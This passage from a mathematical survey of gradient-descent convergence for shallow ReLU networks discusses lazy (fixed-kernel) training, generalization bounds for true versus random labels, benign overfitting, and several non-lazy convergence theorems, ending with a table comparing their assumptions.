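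The number of samples a network could fit depended heavily on the data. Among image sets, networks could fit the most samples from MNIST and the fewest from ImageNet. They could fit even more from tables of census or credit data. With the true labels, convolutional networks, unlike fully connected ones, could fit more samples than they had parameters, because a network that has learned the patterns in the images can label many of them correctly without memorising the labels.

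Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also compared SGD with full gradient descent. SGD ended at minima that fitted more training samples, contrary to the common view that its noise limits fitting. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this advantage appeared with the true labels but not with random ones. So the best available evidence gives no reason to expect SGD to need a smaller width than gradient descent when the labels are arbitrary. The three experiments that trained only the hidden layer cannot settle the question, because all of them used every sample at every step.

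## Convergence when the hidden weights move far

The guarantees for arbitrary labels mostly rely on the hidden weights barely moving, which keeps the kernel near its starting value. Critics object that a network with a fixed kernel is only a kernel method and learns no new features of its inputs. If they are right, the proofs describe a kind of training that has little to do with why people use neural networks.

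### What a network with a fixed kernel computes

Let h(x, x′) be the infinite-width kernel for a pair of inputs, so that H∞_ij = h(x_i, x_j). If the kernel stays fixed and the network's output starts at zero, the prediction on a new input x changes at the rate Σ_j h(x, x_j)(y_j − u_j). The vector of errors y − u at time t is exp(−H∞t)y, and its integral over all time is (H∞)⁻¹y. After training, the network therefore computes

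f(x) = Σ_j c_j h(x, x_j), where c = (H∞)⁻¹y.

This is kernel regression with a fixed kernel h(x, x′), which for inputs of length one depends only on the angle between x and x′. If the labels depend on just one of 1,000 coordinates, a network whose neurons can turn towards that coordinate may learn from the data which one matters. Researchers call this feature learning. The fixed kernel weights all 1,000 coordinates equally, whatever the labels are.

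Chizat and colleagues measured how much worse networks perform on CIFAR10 when training is lazy. They trained two widened convolutional networks in the usual way, then again with the output multiplied by 10⁷, which made training lazy. In the lazy runs, the neurons were on for the same inputs after training as before.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
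| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks performed poorly even on their own training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning: some components of the error shrink too slowly for training to remove them, although a linear model with this many weights should be able to fit all the training images. The gap may partly reflect the architecture, since another group reached 77.4% accuracy with a linearised network of a special design. These networks are also deep, with every layer trained.

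In a second experiment, closer to the one-hidden-layer case, Chizat and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on labels generated by a three-neuron network with 100-dimensional inputs. With the factor 1/√m, the error on new inputs became large as the width grew, whereas with 1/m it stayed close to zero.

### Why the scale of the output matters

In the earlier calculation for the factor 1/√m, each active neuron's weighted sum had to change by 2/√m to raise f(x) by 1. Under the factor 1/m, a change of s in each active neuron's weighted sum changes f(x) by s/2, so raising f(x) by 1 requires each sum to change by 2 at any width.

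Each neuron's weighted sum starts as a standard normal number, so a change of 2 is large. Half of the active neurons have a negative output weight, and their weighted sums must fall to raise f(x). About 95% of these neurons would switch off for this input before their sums had fallen by 2. Under these conditions the kernel cannot stay fixed, even with more neurons, so width alone does not make a network lazy.

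### In defence of the lazy case

Razborov grants that the criticism has some basis but replies that, for regression, the evidence of convergence outside the lazy regime is "fragmentary or empirical at best". Razborov sees the lazy regime as a toy case, of the kind mathematicians use to build tools for hard problems. The empirical evidence includes Razborov's own runs, in which up to 42% of the neuron–input pairs switched.

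St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the premise that lazy networks learn no features. They train deep ReLU networks and find that each neuron's output changes less as the width grows, but the combined change over the last hidden layer does not vanish. This is consistent with the arithmetic for one hidden layer, where the squared changes add up to 2 at any width if half of the m neurons change their output by 2/√m each.

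This does not fully answer the critics. The vector of all hidden-neuron outputs has a length of about √(m/2), so its relative change is still only about 2/√m. A more practical defence is that kernels often predict well. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which kernel predictors often beat finite networks, though conventional convolutional networks usually beat the kernels.

### What the fixed kernel guarantees on new data

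A fixed kernel also makes it possible to bound the error on new inputs before any training takes place. Arora and colleagues start from the total distance the hidden weights travel. With a fixed kernel, the displacement is Jᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y, and since JJᵀ is the kernel matrix itself, its squared length is yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y. Networks that stay within a total distance B of their start form a limited class of functions. Their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random signs, is at most about B/√(2n). A standard theorem bounds the gap between test and training loss by twice the complexity plus a small term. Since the training loss is essentially zero, the test loss is at most

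√(2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n),

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ0δ))/n). This holds for losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction does. For labels +1 and −1 it also bounds the share of wrong classifications. The width must be polynomial in n, 1/λ0 and 1/δ and the starting weights must be small, but neither appears in the bound.

To see why the bound separates true from random labels, write it in terms of the eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i of H∞:

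yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y = Σ_i (v_i·y)²/λ_i.

For random signs, each squared projection averages 1, so the sum averages Σ_i 1/λ_i. The eigenvalues average ½, so this is at least 2n. The quantity under the root is then at least 4 on average, and even a bound of about 2 is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. If the labels are a linear function β·x, Arora and colleagues prove that yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is at most 9‖β‖², however many samples there are. For ‖β‖ = 1 and 10,000 samples, the main term of the bound is at most about 0.042.

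The two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radian show the same effect. The value of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is about 2 when their labels are equal (1, 1) and about 109 when they are opposite (1, −1).

Arora and colleagues took two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR and replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The bound closely followed the upward trend in measured test error.

The bound also shows which functions a fixed kernel can learn from few samples. Arora and colleagues show this for linear functions, even powers (β·x)², (β·x)⁴ and so on, and sums of these. Cubes are missing because the power series of H∞ has no odd powers of x_i·x_j above the first.

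### Fitting noisy labels without spoiling predictions

Real labels often mix a signal with noise. An exact fit has to reproduce the noise, which behaves like random labels, so the bound of Arora and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. When the input dimension is fixed, the exact fit to noisy data does not approach the best possible predictor as the number of samples grows, for several kinds of fixed kernels, including neural tangent kernels.

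Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, avoid this by changing the starting weights. The output signs stay fixed while gradient flow trains the hidden weights and biases. A small share of the neurons start with Gaussian weights. Every other neuron starts active only on a tiny cap of the sphere around a random centre, and the caps shrink as n grows.

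With high probability, the caps are so small that no local neuron is active on two training samples. The local neurons then add the same constant to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and leave the other entries unchanged. If G is the kernel matrix of the Gaussian neurons, the full kernel matrix is proportional to G + rI for some r > 0. Inverting G + rI instead of G is ridge regression, a standard way to smooth out noise. The Gaussian neurons therefore learn a smoothed version of the signal, and the local neurons fit the remaining errors with narrow spikes that new inputs rarely land on.

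For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, Park and colleagues prove that the training error and the excess test error both tend to zero as n grows, at all sufficiently late times. The weights also converge to an exact fit. The required width is polynomial in n but large. For 1,000 samples on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions and a failure probability of 10%, their formulas give a local neuron a probability of about 5·10⁻¹⁰ of being active on a given sample, so the network needs about two billion neurons to have, on average, one active on that sample. The training time grows roughly like n³.

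The proof still relies on a nearly fixed kernel. Good predictions on noisy data therefore do not require feature learning, at least in this setting, where the starting weights already suit the problem.

### Giving some neurons a larger scale

Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2023), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, prove convergence for a network in which some hidden weights move far. As in the model of Du and colleagues, the output signs a_r are random and frozen, and gradient flow trains only the hidden weights. The difference is that each neuron has its own scale:

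f(x) = Σ_r √(s_r) a_r σ(w_r·x/√d), with s_r = γ/m + (1 − γ)p_r.

The numbers p_r add up to 1 and decrease with r in a fixed pattern, for example in proportion to 1/r². If γ = 1, every neuron has the usual scale of 1/√m. If γ = ½ and p_r is proportional to 1/r², the first neuron has a scale of about 0.55 at any large width, whereas the usual scale is 0.01 at a width of 10,000.

Training can change the kernel substantially, so the proof can't rely on the kernel staying near its starting value. Caron and colleagues split the kernel into two parts. One comes from the terms γ/m and weights all neurons equally, and the other comes from the terms (1 − γ)p_r. Neither part has negative eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is at least that of the first part, however much the second changes. The first part barely changes because few neurons move far, and each of them has a weight of only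 γ/m in it.

For every γ > 0, the training error falls exponentially to zero with high probability if the network is wide enough, the inputs have length at most one, and no two inputs are parallel. The labels can be any bounded numbers. For ReLU and inputs of length one, the required width is of order n⁶d/(λ0⁶γ²δ⁵), where the factor d arises because the network divides the weighted sums by √d. The guaranteed rate is proportional to γ, and halving γ quadruples the required width.

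The theorem cannot extend to γ = 0 without further conditions. If γ = 0 and the p_r are equal for the first K neurons and zero for the rest, the model is an ordinary network of width K, which may be too small to fit the data.

Caron and colleagues' evidence for feature learning is weaker than their convergence theorem. They prove that, when γ < 1, the expected initial velocity of the weights does not vanish as the network grows. For smooth activations, the same is true of the kernel's expected rate of change. But the labels do not appear in these formulas, because they are multiplied by a random sign a_r and average out. The formulas reflect only each neuron's tendency to shrink its own random starting output. A neuron's actual initial velocity does depend on the labels, and it is of order √(s_r).

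In experiments on 100 random inputs in 50 dimensions, networks of 2,000 neurons reached near-zero training error whenever γ was positive, and they did so fastest at γ = 1. With smaller γ, the weights and the kernel changed more. On real regression data, networks with smaller γ also kept a lower training error after Caron and colleagues removed the least important neurons, which suggests that a few neurons had learned most of what was needed to fit the data.

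### Infinitely many neurons

With the factor 1/m, f(x) is an average over neurons. In the limit of infinite width, called the mean-field limit, it becomes an average over a probability distribution of neurons, and training moves this distribution. The average is linear in the distribution, so the squared loss is convex in the distribution even though it is not convex in the weights.

In the earlier example with f(x) = |x|, averaging the weights of two perfect networks gave a network that outputs zero. Mixing the two distributions, by taking half of the neurons from each network, gives a network that still computes |x|.

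Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches a global minimum. Gradient flow only moves existing neurons, so it can stall where they all have zero gradient, even if adding a neuron in another direction would lower the loss. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, rule this out by starting with neurons in every direction. The neurons move continuously, so they continue to cover every direction, and some always point where the loss can still fall. Scaling up a ReLU neuron's weights scales up its output, so these neurons can grow and move the flow away from the point where it would have stalled.

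Chizat and Bach prove that if the infinite-width flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. If no two inputs in a finite training set are parallel and the weights are not penalized, the minimum loss is zero. The general result covers training both layers, but it excludes the usual ReLU network because the kinks leave the flow undefined. They therefore give each ReLU neuron a fixed sign and replace each hidden weight θ by θ|θ|. Only the θ are trained, so this version is a form of hidden-layer-only training.

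The theorem gives no convergence rate and no finite width at which the result holds. It assumes that the flow converges, which Chizat and Bach could not prove in interesting cases, and it needs a regularity condition that is hard to check. In a small experiment with two-dimensional inputs and labels from a four-neuron network, SGD failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100.

Chizat and Bach contrast their result with a theorem by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, also from 2018, that does give quantitative bounds. It shows that SGD with added noise converges to an approximate minimum, because the noise spreads the neurons around.

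### Nearly orthogonal inputs

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* proves convergence at finite width for starting weights of any size, so it covers both lazy and non-lazy training. Gradient flow trains both layers. For n inputs of length one and labels of equal magnitude, the theorem requires that the matrix of inner products x_i·x_j differ from the identity by less than 1/√n in spectral norm. A width of 4 log(n/ε) is then enough for the loss to converge to zero exponentially fast with probability at least 1 − ε. For 1,000 samples and a 1% failure probability, that is 47 neurons.

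The loss keeps falling as long as every sample has at least one active neuron, so the proof needs only one per sample. It also requires each output weight to start at least as large in absolute value as the norm of its neuron's hidden weight vector. Gradient flow keeps a_r² − ‖w_r‖² constant, so no output weight changes sign. If a neuron with the right output sign is active on a sample at the start, some such neuron stays active on it, because the other samples hardly affect the neuron's response to that sample.

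The logarithm comes from a union bound over the n samples. A random neuron is on for a given sample and has the right sign with probability ¼, so the probability that none of the m neurons does both is (3/4)^m. The probability that this happens for at least one sample is at most n·(3/4)^m, which is below ε once m exceeds about 3.5 log(n/ε).

The restriction on the inputs is severe. For random inputs the spectral norm in this condition is about 2√(n/d), so d has to be about 4n², or four million dimensions for 1,000 samples. The labels must also stay away from zero, and the condition is stricter if their sizes vary. Some restriction of this kind is necessary at small widths. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) show that with highly correlated inputs the neurons can all line up in one direction early in training, and the network then cannot fit the data.

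A related theorem by Chen, Vanden-Eijnden and Bruna trains only the hidden weights, but it needs large output weights when n is large.

### Two neurons, and networks of almost any kind

*When Both Layers Learn* reduces the network to two neurons by restricting the labels to a linear function β·x of Gaussian inputs. Gradient descent can still get stuck on this problem. With the output weights frozen at +1 and −1 and both neurons started near 1.5β, it stalled with both neurons pointing along β, one twice as long as the other. The network then output β·x where that is positive and zero elsewhere. There are infinitely many such stationary points, and none has a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

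The convergence theorem avoids them by starting from small random weights, with one positive and one negative output weight. The neurons turn towards β and −β, grow, and then converge to the exact solution at a geometric rate. A number of samples proportional to d is enough, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in d. The output signs matter because, when they were chosen at random, the two-neuron network got stuck whenever both were the same.

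*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a broad family of networks, including multi-layer transformers. For almost all starting weights, gradient descent reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point. The proof needs activations with convergent power series, such as tanh, so it does not cover ReLU. The step size can depend on the depth and the narrowest layers instead of the greatest width.

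A stationary point may still have a large training error. Wang proves that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of measure zero is a global minimum. But convergence to a neighbourhood does not by itself bring the loss to zero, and gradient descent may approach a point in the exceptional set without ever reaching it.

### What each result gives up

| Result | Layers trained | Inputs and labels | Width | What training reaches | Main concession |
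|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caron and colleagues | Hidden | No two inputs parallel, any bounded labels | Order n⁶d/λ0⁶ for ReLU | Zero error, exponentially fast | Part of the network stays lazy |
| Chizat and Bach | Both; hidden only in the ReLU version | General | Infinite | Global minimum, if the flow converges | Finite width and a rate |
| *Weakly Interacting Data* | Both | Nearly orthogonal inputs, labels away from zero | 4 log(n/ε) | Zero error, exponentially fast | General inputs |
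| *When Both Layers Learn* | Both | Gaussian inputs, linear labels | 2 | Exact solution, geometric rate | Arbitrary labels |
| Wang | All | Broad class | Finite | Neighbourhood of a stationary point | Global optimality |

Among convergence results that let the hidden weights move far, only that of Caron and colleagues combines a frozen output layer, finite width, general inputs and arbitrary labels. However, their convergence rate comes entirely from the equally scaled part of the kernel, which behaves as in lazy training. The neurons that move far may speed up the fit or learn useful features, but the proof shows only that they do not prevent convergence.
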